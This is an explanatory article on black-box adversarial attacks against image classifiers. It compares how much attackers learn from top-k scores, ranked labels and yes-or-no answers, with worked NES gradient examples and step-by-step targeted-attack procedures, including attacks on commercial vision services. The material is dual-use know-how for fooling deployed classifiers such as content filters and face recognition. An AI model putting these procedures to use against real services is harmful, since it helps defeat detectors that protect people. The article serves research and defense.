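# Black-box attacks on classifiers that use top-k feedback, compared with attacks that use yes-or-no feedback

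## What does one answer from a classifier tell an attacker?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A black-box attack tries to make a classifier give a wrong answer without seeing its internal workings. The attacker sends in a picture, reads the answer, changes the picture slightly and sends it in again. Some services return their k most likely classes (the "top k"), with or without a score for each, while others reveal little more than whether the latest attempt worked. A longer answer holds more information, so it should let the attacker use fewer queries. How many fewer depends on how much of that information is useful for the attack.

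### The attacker's task

The example throughout is a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird with red legs. It comes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the classifiers discussed here choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, including "redshank". Each classifier receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right…*, ran the photograph through four well-known classifiers, and all four ranked "redshank" first.

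An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. A person would still see a redshank in an altered image of one, for example. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class, such as "ruddy turnstone", another shorebird. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class, such as "sports car", uses a targeted attack.

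The perturbation limit is the largest change to the input that still counts as slight. The change is usually measured by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Paniagua and colleagues give 8/255 as the common threshold for a change that the eye misses, meaning that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. For an original picture x, an altered picture x′ and a limit ε, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and that the classifier assign x′ to the target class or, in an untargeted attack, to any class except the original one.

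An attacker who has the model's parameters (the "white-box" case) can compute the gradient exactly. The gradient is the direction in which to change the 150,528 numbers so that the score for "sports car" rises fastest. A black-box attacker can only query the model, and can at best estimate the gradient from the answers.

Queries cost money and take time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would have cost about $2,400. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so a million queries would have taken more than nine hours. A service may also treat a large number of near-identical pictures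 as fraud. Researchers therefore set a query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may send to the model for one adversarial example. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal within both the perturbation limit and the query budget.

A success rate means little without the query limit and the limit on changes to the image. GuidedRay is an attack that sees only the classifier's top label. Against an ImageNet classifier, with changes limited to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 8/255), its untargeted version succeeded in 46.7% of attempts within 500 queries and 93.9% within 5,000. For targeted attacks, Yuan and colleagues raised the limit on changes to 0.2 and gave the attacker one example photograph of the target class, but the success rate within 5,000 queries was still only 40.2%. HopSkipJumpAttack, an older method in the same tests, scored higher on the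 targeted task (35.5%) than on the untargeted one (19.2%). The looser limit is the likely reason, and a reader who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that targeted attacks are easier.

### Six levels of feedback

Full scores are the most informative answer. They give a number for every one of the 1,000 classes, including "sports car", even if it ranks 700th. Scores are useful because they change when the picture changes. Suppose a faint change to the photograph lowers the score for "redshank" from 0.912 to 0.911 (the figures are invented). The attacker now knows that the change helped, although "redshank" still has by far the highest score.

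Top-k scores are the k highest-scoring classes with their scores. For the redshank photograph and k = 5, the classifier ResNet-50 would return scores for redshank, ruddy turnstone, red-backed sandpiper, dowitcher and oystercatcher. How much information the attacker loses compared with full scores depends on the goal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that untargeted attacks commonly try to shrink the gap between the two highest scores. A service that returns only the top two classes with their scores reveals that gap in full. A targeted attacker loses more, because "sports car" is not among the five shorebirds and the attacker can't see its score until it enters the top five.

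Commercial computer vision services often expose top-k confidence scores, according to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of black-box attacks in the real world.

The scores are not always probabilities. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, its scores did not sum to one, and the number of classes it returned varied from query to query.

With ranked top-k labels, the attacker sees the same five names in the same order, but without the scores. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of photo-tagging apps, which label a picture but don't show scores. The attacker can see that "dowitcher" ranks fourth, but not how close it is to overtaking "red-backed sandpiper".

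An unordered top-k set also drops the order, as an app would if it listed its tags alphabetically. For example, ResNet-50 ranks the ruddy turnstone second and the red-backed sandpiper third, while ViT-B ranks them the other way round. The two classifiers therefore return different ranked lists but the same unordered set.

At the next level, the attacker sees only the top label, "redshank". Researchers call attacks in this setting hard-label or decision-based. At the last level, the attacker gets binary feedback, one bit per query that indicates whether the input meets the attacker's goal.

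An attacker can always discard information, for example by reducing full scores to the top five, then to ranked labels, and finally to a yes or no. The best possible attack therefore never needs more queries with top-k scores or ranked labels than with binary feedback, though this does not necessarily hold for published attacks. An unordered set of labels is an exception because it does not show which label is first. If "sports car" is in the set, it could be first or fifth, so an attacker who wants it first cannot tell whether the attack has worked.

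The names for these levels differ between papers, which can confuse readers. Ilyas and colleagues use "partial information" for top-k scores and "label-only" for ranked labels without scores, including the case k = 1, where the attacker sees only the top label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, uses "top-k" only for scores and has no category for ranked labels without scores.

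| Feedback | Answer for the redshank photograph, with k = 5 | Name in Ilyas and colleagues | Name in Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1,000 scores | black-box setting | complete confidence vector |
| Top-k scores | five names with scores | partial information | top-k |
| Ranked top-k labels | five names in order | label-only | none |
| Unordered top-k set | five names in no order | none | none |
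| Top label | "redshank" | label-only, k = 1 | hard-label |
| Binary feedback | "no" | none | none |

The term "top-1" is ambiguous. In a paper on scores, it can mean the top label and its score, which is more than a hard-label attacker gets. Suya and colleagues consider top-k scores the most likely setting for attacks on deployed classifiers, but they found only one attack designed explicitly for that setting, by Ilyas and colleagues.

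### Top-k as the attacker's goal

In several papers, "top-k" in the title describes the attacker's goal, which is to change all k leading predictions, rather than the feedback the attacker receives. In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) alter a picture of an agama lizard until a classifier returns twenty randomly chosen classes in a prescribed order, beginning with sea cucumber, barrow and odometer. They call this an ordered top-K attack. It is a white-box attack, so the attacker has full access to the model and does not rely on query answers.

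*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this goal to black-box attacks in which the attacker sees full scores. It counts an untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier as successful when the original class is no longer in the top K. A targeted attack succeeds when the top K consists of exactly the K classes the attacker chose, in any order. With K = 1, these are the usual conditions for success.

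An attacker's goal and the feedback it receives can vary independently. One attacker may see the classifier's top five classes in order and try to change only the top class, while another may see all 1,000 scores and try to change the top five. Only the first case is relevant to how useful a top-k answer is, and from here on "top-k" refers to feedback.

### Where yes-or-no answers come from

Most feedback described as binary in the literature is binary because the attack discards information. The classifier returns one of 1,000 labels, and the attack keeps only whether that label means success. Chen and colleagues define success using a function S(x′). For a targeted attack, S(x′) is the score of the target class minus the highest score among all other classes. For an untargeted attack, it is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. In both cases the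 attack has succeeded when S(x′) is above zero, and the points where S(x′) equals zero form the decision boundary between success and failure.

An attacker who sees only the top label cannot compute S, but can work out its sign, because the sign depends only on which class came first. HopSkipJumpAttack uses only this sign, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. In a targeted attack that tries to get the redshank photograph classified as "sports car", the answers "redshank", "ruddy turnstone" and "minivan" all become −1. A picture classified as a minivan may be closer to "sports car" than one classified as a bird, but the algorithm doesn't use that information.

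Other systems have only two classes. Suya and colleagues mention face recognition that reports a match or a mismatch. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that label an input malicious or benign. The attacker starts with a malicious input and tries to get it labeled benign. With two classes, each input has only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The attacker also learns no more from a ranked list than from the top label, because the other class must come second.

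When a classifier has only two classes, an attacker learns nothing more from a ranking than from the top label, but would still learn something from a score. Clarifai's detector for indecent images had two classes, yet Ilyas and colleagues report that it returned a probability, so its users had full scores. A two-class classifier gives binary feedback only if the service returns the label alone.

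### How much one answer can carry

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies were equally likely beforehand. An answer with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits, reaching that maximum only if all M values were equally likely. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this gives the following figures.

| Answer | Number of possible answers | Most it can carry |
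|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 2 | 1 bit |
| Top label | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Unordered top five | 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ÷ 120, or about 8.25 trillion | about 43 bits |
| Ranked top five | 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996, or about 990 trillion | about 50 bits |

Dividing by 120 removes the 120 possible orders of the five names, so the order accounts for the last 7 bits. Scores have no such fixed limit, because the number of bits depends on how many digits the service prints. A thousand scores stored as 32-bit numbers take 32,000 bits.

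A ranked top five carries far less information than the fifty yes-or-no answers these figures suggest, because the attacker can predict most of it. For the redshank photograph, ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, two networks of quite different design, return the same top five in the same order. ViT-B swaps second and third place. DenseNet-121 moves the oystercatcher up to fourth, with "breakwater" fifth and the dowitcher sixth. An attacker who held one of these networks as a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the target, could have guessed most of the target's answer before sending the first query.

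The answers to later queries are even more predictable, because each picture differs only slightly from one the attacker has already sent. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, point out that small changes in the input do not change the top label, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot use the obvious method of nudging the picture and measuring the difference. A ranked list changes somewhat more often, whenever two neighbouring classes trade places, but it too stays the same between those points. If the five shorebirds remain in the top five and the redshank remains first, the top label and the unordered set give the attacker no information. The ranked list can show the other four birds in 24 orders, so it gives at most 4.6 bits instead of 50.

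An answer carries far less information when the attacker can usually predict it, even if surprises are possible. If the attacker is 99% sure that the next answer will repeat the last one, a yes-or-no answer carries about 0.08 bits. A ranked list carries at most about 0.6 bits, and only if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 990 trillion possible lists.

A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information. Attackers can get close to that maximum by choosing queries near the decision boundary, where success and failure can be about equally likely. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates gradients from queries in this region.

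The information in an answer also has to be relevant to the attacker's goal. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured only this relevant information in attacks on seven language models. For attacks that adapted each query to the earlier answers, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the relevant information per answer, so doubling the information halved the queries. These attacks took about a thousand queries when they saw only the models' text, and about a hundred when they also saw the models' word-by-word scores. Attacks that worked through a fixed set of queries gained nothing from the scores, because they never used them. The numbers would not carry over to image classifiers, but the distinction between relevant and irrelevant information does. An attacker who wants a photograph of a bird classified as "sports car" learns almost nothing when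 "sandpiper" overtakes "turnstone" in the ranked list. If "sports car" appears in fifth place, the attacker learns that the picture is moving the right way, while a yes-or-no answer would still be "no".

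## How does an attack work when the top k classes come with scores?

Most score-based attacks estimate a gradient from the scores of many slightly changed copies of a picture, then move the picture a little in the estimated direction. This works for any class whose score the service returns. Every top-k list includes the score of the first-place class, which an untargeted attacker needs, but the list usually omits the class whose score a targeted attacker needs.

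### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest method is to change one colour value at a time and measure how the score changes. InceptionV3, the ImageNet classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Raising and lowering each value once would take 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, a method that changes all the colour values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of 268,203 numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. The attacker adds a small multiple of u to the current picture and queries the model, then subtracts the same multiple and queries again. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the score rises or falls along u. After repeating this for n directions, the attacker multiplies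 each direction by its slope and takes the average:

g = (1/n) Σ uᵢ × [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Here x is the current picture, F is the score the attacker wants to raise, σ sets the size of the changes, and g is the gradient estimate.

An invented example with only two colour values shows the arithmetic. The score for "sports car" is 0.300. The true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (2, −1), so the score rises when the first value increases or the second decreases. With σ = 0.01, two random directions give the following results.

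| Direction u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.315 | 0.285 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.280 | 0.320 | −2.0 | (0.8, −2.4) |
| Average | | | | (1.15, −0.825) |

The four queries give an estimate of (1.15, −0.825). Its length is wrong, but both signs are right, and Ilyas and colleagues use only the signs. The attacker moves each colour value up or down by a fixed step of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, then clips any value that has moved further from the original picture than the perturbation limit allows. The attacker averages over several pairs of queries because a single pair can give the wrong sign, as the first pair here did for the second colour value.

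The attack sends queries in opposite pairs so that the 0.300 shared by both scores cancels out. With only the "plus" query for each direction, the weights would be 0.315 ÷ 0.01 = 31.5 and 0.280 ÷ 0.01 = 28. Both are positive, even though moving along the second direction lowers the score. Averaging over enough directions would eventually remove this error, but it would take many more queries.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 queries, two for each of 25 random directions. Random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so 25 of them capture only about 1% of the gradient's length (the square root of 25/268,203). The attack still works because the errors differ from step to step and largely cancel, while the small correct part adds up over hundreds of steps.

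The formula has one requirement that matters for top-k feedback: the service must return a score for the chosen class on all 50 queries.

### Why untargeted attacks barely notice the missing scores

In an untargeted attack on the redshank photograph, the attacker can lower the score for "redshank". That score is available throughout the attack, because "redshank" stays in first place until another class overtakes it, at which point the attack has succeeded. A list of one class with its score is therefore enough.

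Many attacks designed for full scores run unchanged on a top-k list. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called SimBA, which works without estimating a gradient. It picks a random direction, such as one colour of one pixel or a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and adds it to the image. If the true class's score falls, the change stays. If not, SimBA tries subtracting the same direction. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. In tests on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images after an average of 1,665 queries. These tests provided all 1,000 scores, but the untargeted algorithm needs only the true class's score and whether that class still ranks first.

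Other attacks minimise the margin, the gap between the true class and its strongest rival. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, write it as

ℓ(x′) = Z(x′)_y − max Z(x′)_i, with the maximum taken over all classes i other than y,

where y is the true class and Z is the network's raw output before it converts its scores to probabilities. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the same test. Computing the margin requires k to be at least 2. If the service returns true probabilities, the difference between their logarithms equals the difference in raw outputs, and the attacker can compute ℓ exactly from the top two.

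Seeing the second score can change which step an attacker prefers. Suppose "redshank" has a score of 0.50 and "ruddy turnstone" 0.30. One change lowers "redshank" to 0.45 and spreads the lost 0.05 over hundreds of other classes. Another lowers "redshank" only to 0.47 but raises "ruddy turnstone" to 0.33. An attacker who sees only the top score prefers the first change. An attacker who sees both scores can compare the margins between them and prefers the second change, which leaves a margin of 0.14 instead of 0.15. With k = 1 the attacker can still make progress, but sometimes chooses the less useful step.

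Commercial services create a different problem, because their labels overlap. Google Cloud Vision may describe one picture as "camera accessory", "optical instrument" and "camera lens", so removing only the first label achieves little. Guo and colleagues therefore tried to remove all three of the original top labels. At each step they lowered the highest score among those three, which is possible as long as one of them stays on the list. The attack succeeds when all three are gone. In one case, Google's service relabelled a picture of camera equipment as "weapon" and "gun". On 50 photographs, SimBA succeeded about 70% of the time within 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for an attack that used only labels.

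*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) set the same goal on the same service. In one example, the top three labels all related to pandas, and none remained after the attack. GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, lowered the correct class's score on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition within 400 queries while changing fewer than 50 pixels. These results are examples of lower scores, a weaker outcome than a changed top label.

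Surrogate models, which the attacker runs locally, reduce the number of queries much further. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) compared several untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, using ten images and at most 500 queries for each. NES succeeded on seven images with an average of 245 queries. The paper's method, which first learns on local models what a successful change tends to look like, succeeded on nine with an average of 8. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models and changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Google's service usually returned ten labels in those tests. A longer list would add little to an attack that ends after three queries, because most of the attack's information comes from the local models.

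The same is true of *DP-TRAE* (2025), which attacked the image-recognition service of the Chinese company Baidu. It tried to make the service get all three top categories wrong and succeeded on 92% of 50 images. Because the attack started with a change computed on a local model, the service misclassified many of the images before the attack had used up its queries.

### Why targeted attacks do notice

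Making the classifier answer "sports car" is harder. When the attacker uses NES and sends 50 slightly different versions of the redshank photograph, the classifier returns the same five shorebirds for each, so the formula has no "sports car" score to use. If the attacker counts a missing score as zero, every slope is zero and so is the estimated gradient.

The attacker can learn little about the missing score from the five visible ones. If the five are probabilities that add up to 0.97, the other 995 classes split the remaining 0.03, and "sports car" could have almost any share of that. The attacker could lower the scores of all five birds, but this would probably bring a sixth bird onto the list before a car.

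### Starting from a picture of the target

Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem with a partial-information attack that begins with a photograph of a sports car, for which the service does return a "sports car" score. The attack gradually turns this photograph into the redshank photograph while keeping "sports car" in the top k, so that the service still returns its score. With k = 5, the attack proceeds as follows.

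1. The attacker takes a photograph of a sports car and clips its colour values so that none differs from the redshank photograph by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Sports car" must still be in the top five.
2. NES estimates the gradient of the "sports car" score at the current picture.
3. The attacker takes a trial step that should raise this score, clips the result to the currently allowed distance from the redshank photograph, and queries it.
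4. If "sports car" is still in the top five, the attacker accepts the new picture and reduces the allowed distance by 0.001.
5. If "sports car" has left the top five, the attacker backtracks and tries a smaller step. If even the smallest permitted step fails, the attacker returns to the last accepted picture, restores the previous distance and halves the size of future reductions.
6. The attack ends when the allowed distance has reached the perturbation limit, 0.05 in these tests, and "sports car" is in first place.

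The final image still looks like a redshank to a person because no colour value differs from the original photograph by more than 0.05. This attack starts with an image in the target class and moves it towards the original photograph, which is the reverse of an ordinary NES attack.

The two alternating goals can be written as

ε_t = the smallest ε′ for which rank(y | Π_ε′(x_{t−1})) ≤ k

x_t = the picture x′ that maximises P(y | Π_ε(x′)), with ε = ε_{t−1}

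Here y is the target class, and Π_ε clips a picture to within ε of the original. The first line reduces the distance as far as possible while keeping the target in the top k, and the second raises the target's score. The published version has two slips that affect implementation. It requires the rank to be less than k, which is impossible when k = 1, and its pseudocode subtracts the gradient step when it should add it to raise the score.

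Backtracking is essential because the attacker can't see the target's score once the target drops off the top-k list. The attacker then can't tell which direction would bring it back, so the last accepted picture is the only safe place to resume. The target can also drop off during the 50 NES queries, each of which has to return its score. Ilyas and colleagues kept the changes to the picture in these queries very small, with σ = 0.001.

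Being this cautious takes many queries. Reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds. Each round uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient and at least one to check the result, so the attack needs about 23,000 queries, not counting any backtracking. The attacker also needs a photograph of the target class, which an ordinary image search will supply for most classes.

### What a larger k changes

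A larger k makes the condition in step 4 easier to meet. With k = 1, "sports car" must stay in first place throughout. With k = 5, "minivan" or even "redshank" can rank first for a while, as long as "sports car" stays in the top five and the attacker can raise its score again later. The attacker can therefore take larger steps and backtrack less often. With k = 1,000, the target is always on the list, so the attacker can use ordinary NES, starting from the redshank photograph.

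The procedure makes little use of the other classes' scores. It reads the target's score, checks that the target is present and, at the end, that it is first. The gradient estimate does not use the scores for "minivan" and "redshank", although the gap between the target and the leading class would show how far the target still has to rise.

There is little evidence on how much a larger k helps. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, gave the attack the top ten scores. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of 1,000 images, with a mean of 104,342 queries. The 2018 version used k = 1 and reported a median of 49,624 queries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very long attacks can pull a mean far above the median. The attack with full scores allows a rough adjustment, since k doesn't affect it.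 Its mean in 2017 was about 2.1 times its median in 2018, and the ratio for the partial-information attack is also about 2.1. This suggests that the nine extra scores saved very few queries, though the settings may also have changed between the two versions.

### Skiers labelled "dog"

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision. They chose a photograph of skiers, which the service gave labels such as "skiing" and "ski", and tried to make the service label it "dog". Because "dog" was not among the labels returned for that photograph, they started the attack from a photograph of a dog. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service's first label was "dog", with a score of 91%.

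The service made the attack harder in two ways. Google did not publish its full list of labels, so the attackers could choose only a target they had already seen in an answer. The number of labels in each answer also varied, so a target could disappear from a shorter answer even if no other class had overtaken it.

The unexplained scores were less of an obstacle. NES only needs a score that rises as the classifier favours the target more. If the service doubled every score, or rescaled them in some other smooth way that kept their order, the gradient would still point in the same direction.

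This was a single demonstration from 2018, with one pair of pictures and no success rate. The perturbation limit was 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The top label for the altered picture was "dog", but the other labels were mostly about the snow. They still included "snow", "winter" and "ice", so the service recognised much of the original scene.

### Starting from a grey picture

*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the result resemble a particular photograph. Its "input-free" attack starts from a uniformly grey picture and changes it until the classifier reports the target class. The attack has no perturbation limit, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. It was intended for attackers with no suitable picture to start from, such as someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system without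 a photograph of its owner.

The attack uses NES, but estimates the gradient for only a small square, typically 64 by 64 pixels, and tiles it across the whole picture. It then has to choose only 12,288 colour values instead of 268,203. With full scores, it got the grey picture classified as each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes after an average of 1,701 queries. Most of the saving over ordinary NES came from tiling. Without tiling, NES needed 3,948 queries from the same grey picture with a perturbation limit, and 3,770 without one.

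Top-k scores require a different procedure, because the classifier may return only "non-object" or "background" for a grey picture. Du and colleagues split the attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker lowers the original label's score until that label drops out of the top k. This is an untargeted attack and needs no hidden scores. In the second, the attacker picks a target from the labels now in the top k and raises its score, reducing the step size whenever the target would otherwise drop out.

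Du and colleagues report one run on each of three systems.

| System | Start | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, top 20 scores | grey picture | "whistle", in fifth place with 1.21% | 10,820 to reach first place |
| Clarifai's food detector | "vegetable", 87.7% | "apple", in 13th place | about 5,000 to reach 90% |
| Baidu's animal detector, top 5 scores | "non-animal" | "purple heron" | 1,500 to remove "non-animal", then 2,400 to reach first place |

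Only the attack on Baidu's detector needed the first stage, because the other two targets were on the list from the start. "Purple heron" first ranked first with a score of 0.042, and another 3,000 queries raised its score to 0.243, about ten times the second-place label's score.

The "whistle" run took more than six times as many queries as the average attack with full scores, even though its target began in fifth place. One run isn't enough to establish how many extra queries an attack needs without the other 980 scores. Du and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the small steps the attack must take to keep the target on the list. They also found that Gaussian directions made slow and unsteady progress, so they switched to the Laplace distribution, which produces more values close to zero and more extreme ones.

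The method avoids needing the missing score by limiting which classes the attacker can target. An attacker who specifically wants "purple heron" has to hope that it appears in the top k when "non-animal" drops out. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues can target any class, but it requires a photograph of that class.

### Later attacks

Later researchers have done little to improve targeted attacks with top-k scores. The main exception is Suya and colleagues, who borrowed ideas from the partial-information attack to adapt Square Attack, a random-search method for full scores, to top-k scores.

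ECLIPSE, the targeted attack in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, shows that this problem is easy to overlook. It was designed with top-k services in mind, but it begins by reading the target class's score for the unaltered picture, which such a service may not provide. In the experiments, ECLIPSE changed photographs of cats until the classifier reported "dog", a class that may well appear in the top five for a cat. It would have no starting score if the picture showed a redshank and the target class were "sports car".

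The targeted attack by Reza and colleagues needs scores for every class because it weights each random direction by how much that direction changes the probability of each target class, and the target classes may start hundreds of places down the ranking.

Some recent attacks on commercial services ignore the scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a label-only attack on image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. On Tencent's service, the attack improved the success rate by more than 44% over the strongest competing label-only attack, with fewer queries. Guo and colleagues had attacked the same Google service seven years earlier using its scores.

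## How can a ranked list of labels stand in for scores?

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack for classifiers that return ranked labels without scores. It converts the target label's rank into a number and averages that number over many noisy copies of the image. The average then replaces the target label's score in the attack on top-k scores.

### From a rank to a slope

Ilyas and colleagues call the first number the discretized score:

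R(x) = k − rank(y | x)

Here y is the target class and rank(y | x) is its place in the list for picture x. With k = 5, R is 4 for a target in first place, 3 for second place, and 0 for fifth. The paper sets no value for a target that is missing from the list. The simplest convention is to count it as sixth, which gives R = −1. Its true place could be anywhere from 6 to 1,000.

R alone is a poor guide because it is a step function, like the measure of success that *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* describes for attackers who see only the top label. NES compares pairs of nearly identical pictures, and the rank is usually the same for both, so the estimated slope is zero.

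Ilyas and colleagues get around this by adding noise. The attacker makes many copies of the picture, changes every colour value in each copy by a random amount between −μ and μ, and averages R over the copies. The result is the proxy score:

S(x) = the average of R(x + δ) over random noise δ

Ilyas and colleagues describe the idea behind it in a short explanation of the attack: the more adversarial a picture is, the more likely its noisy versions are to be adversarial too.

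Suppose "sports car" is in third place and close to overtaking the class in second. The noise pushes 10% of the copies past the point where the two classes swap, so S = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. A small step in the right direction raises that share to 20%, and S rises to 2.2. R doesn't change, because "sports car" is still in third place for the picture itself. Averaging makes S rise gradually where R would jump, because the share of copies past the crossing point grows gradually as the picture approaches it.

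The attack then follows the procedure for top-k scores, since the attacker doesn't need scores to check that "sports car" is still in the top k. The only change is that NES estimates the gradient of S instead of the gradient of the target's probability. The published code, labsix's *limited blackbox attacks*, prepares starting pictures for both attacks in the same way.

### A worked example

In this invented example, k = 5 and the attacker makes five noisy copies before a step and five after it.

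| Noisy copy | Rank before the step | R | Rank after the step | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | absent | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average (S) | | 1.4 | | 2.0 |

The proxy score rises from 1.4 to 2.0, which suggests that the step helped. "Sports car" does not rank first in any of the ten copies, so an attacker with binary feedback would get ten failures and see no progress.

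Five copies are too few to be sure that the improvement is real, though. Because the ranks vary so widely, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9, larger than the 0.6 improvement. With 50 copies before and 50 after, and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.3.

The rank assigned to a missing target also affects the result. If the attacker counted a missing target as tenth instead of sixth, S would start at 0.6, and the same step would appear to gain 1.4. A harsher penalty gives more weight to keeping the target in the list.

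R also treats adjacent places as equally far apart, but the gaps between their scores usually differ. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports that, on 100 ImageNet pictures, the top class had an average score of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.08. In a picture like that, a target can move from fifth place to second by gaining a few hundredths, but it then has to close a gap of about 0.7 to reach first. S would rise quickly and then stall at second place, with most of the score gap still to close.

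### When the list has only one label

With k = 1, the discretized score is 0 if the target is first and, under the same convention for absent targets, −1 if it isn't. If the target is "sports car" and 35 of 50 noisy copies get that label, S is −15/50, or −0.3, which is the share of copies with the target label, 0.7, minus 1. The 1 cancels out when NES subtracts one proxy score from another, so only the share matters.

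The method then runs on yes-or-no feedback, because the attacker needs to know only whether each copy got the target label. Chen and colleagues, who developed HopSkipJumpAttack, therefore treat it as a decision-based attack and call it "Limited Attack".

Ilyas and colleagues tested the label-only attack just with k = 1. They wanted a method that would work with a single label but could use extra labels when a service returned them. Their attack had a 90% success rate on 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries, which confirms that it can work with a single label. They did not measure how many queries a list of five or ten labels would save, so the advantage in the worked example remains untested.

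### The cost of a gradient estimate

When the service returns the target's score, one gradient estimate takes 50 queries, one for each of 50 slightly changed pictures. Without scores, the attacker needs a proxy score for each picture. Ilyas and colleagues computed each proxy score by averaging over 50 noisy copies of the picture, so one gradient estimate took 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries.

At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, one estimate would have cost $6, compared with 12 cents when the score is visible. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service accepted, the estimate would have taken 83 seconds instead of less than two. Over its 450 or more rounds, the attack would need more than 1.1 million queries instead of about 23,000.

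*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical limits at between a few hundred and a few thousand queries for the whole attack, and the 2018 method could use that many on a single estimate.

The attacker still has to query every noisy copy, however long the list is. A longer list can reduce the total number of queries only by making each answer more informative, so that the attacker needs fewer copies or fewer rounds.

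Some of the queries look avoidable even without a longer list. NES already averages over random changes to the picture, and its derivation does not require a smooth score, so an attacker could apply it to R directly and estimate the slope of an averaged R. The 50 extra copies mainly make the weight of each direction more reliable. HopSkipJumpAttack leaves them out and uses one answer per random direction, so 2,500 queries would cover 2,500 directions instead of 25 opposite pairs. Chen and colleagues weight each direction by +1 or −1, for success or failure. R could serve as the weight instead, which would let the attack use a ranked list with fewer queries, but they did not try this.

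### Where ranks carry a signal

Whether the attacker learns more from a ranked list than from a yes-or-no answer depends on where the target label ranks in the lists returned for the noisy copies. With k = 5, there are four cases.

| Place of "sports car" in the noisy copies | Ranked list | Binary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from every copy | No signal (S = −1) | No signal |
| In the list in some or all copies, but never first | Signal, if the rank varies | No signal |
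| First in some copies | Signal | Signal |
| First in every copy | No signal (S = 4) | No signal |

The first case is the one that stops an attack, and starting from a photograph of the target class avoids it.

The last case does little harm. If "sports car" is first in every copy, the attacker has no gradient but doesn't need one yet, and can keep moving the picture towards the redshank until some copies lose the label.

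The second case is the only one in which the ranked list shows progress that binary feedback misses entirely. An attacker with binary feedback can avoid that case by keeping the picture at a point where the target is first in some copies but not in others. The ranks still add some detail there, because they distinguish a copy in which the target came second from one in which it came fifth. The main benefit of a longer list is that the attacker can still track the target when it slips out of first place.

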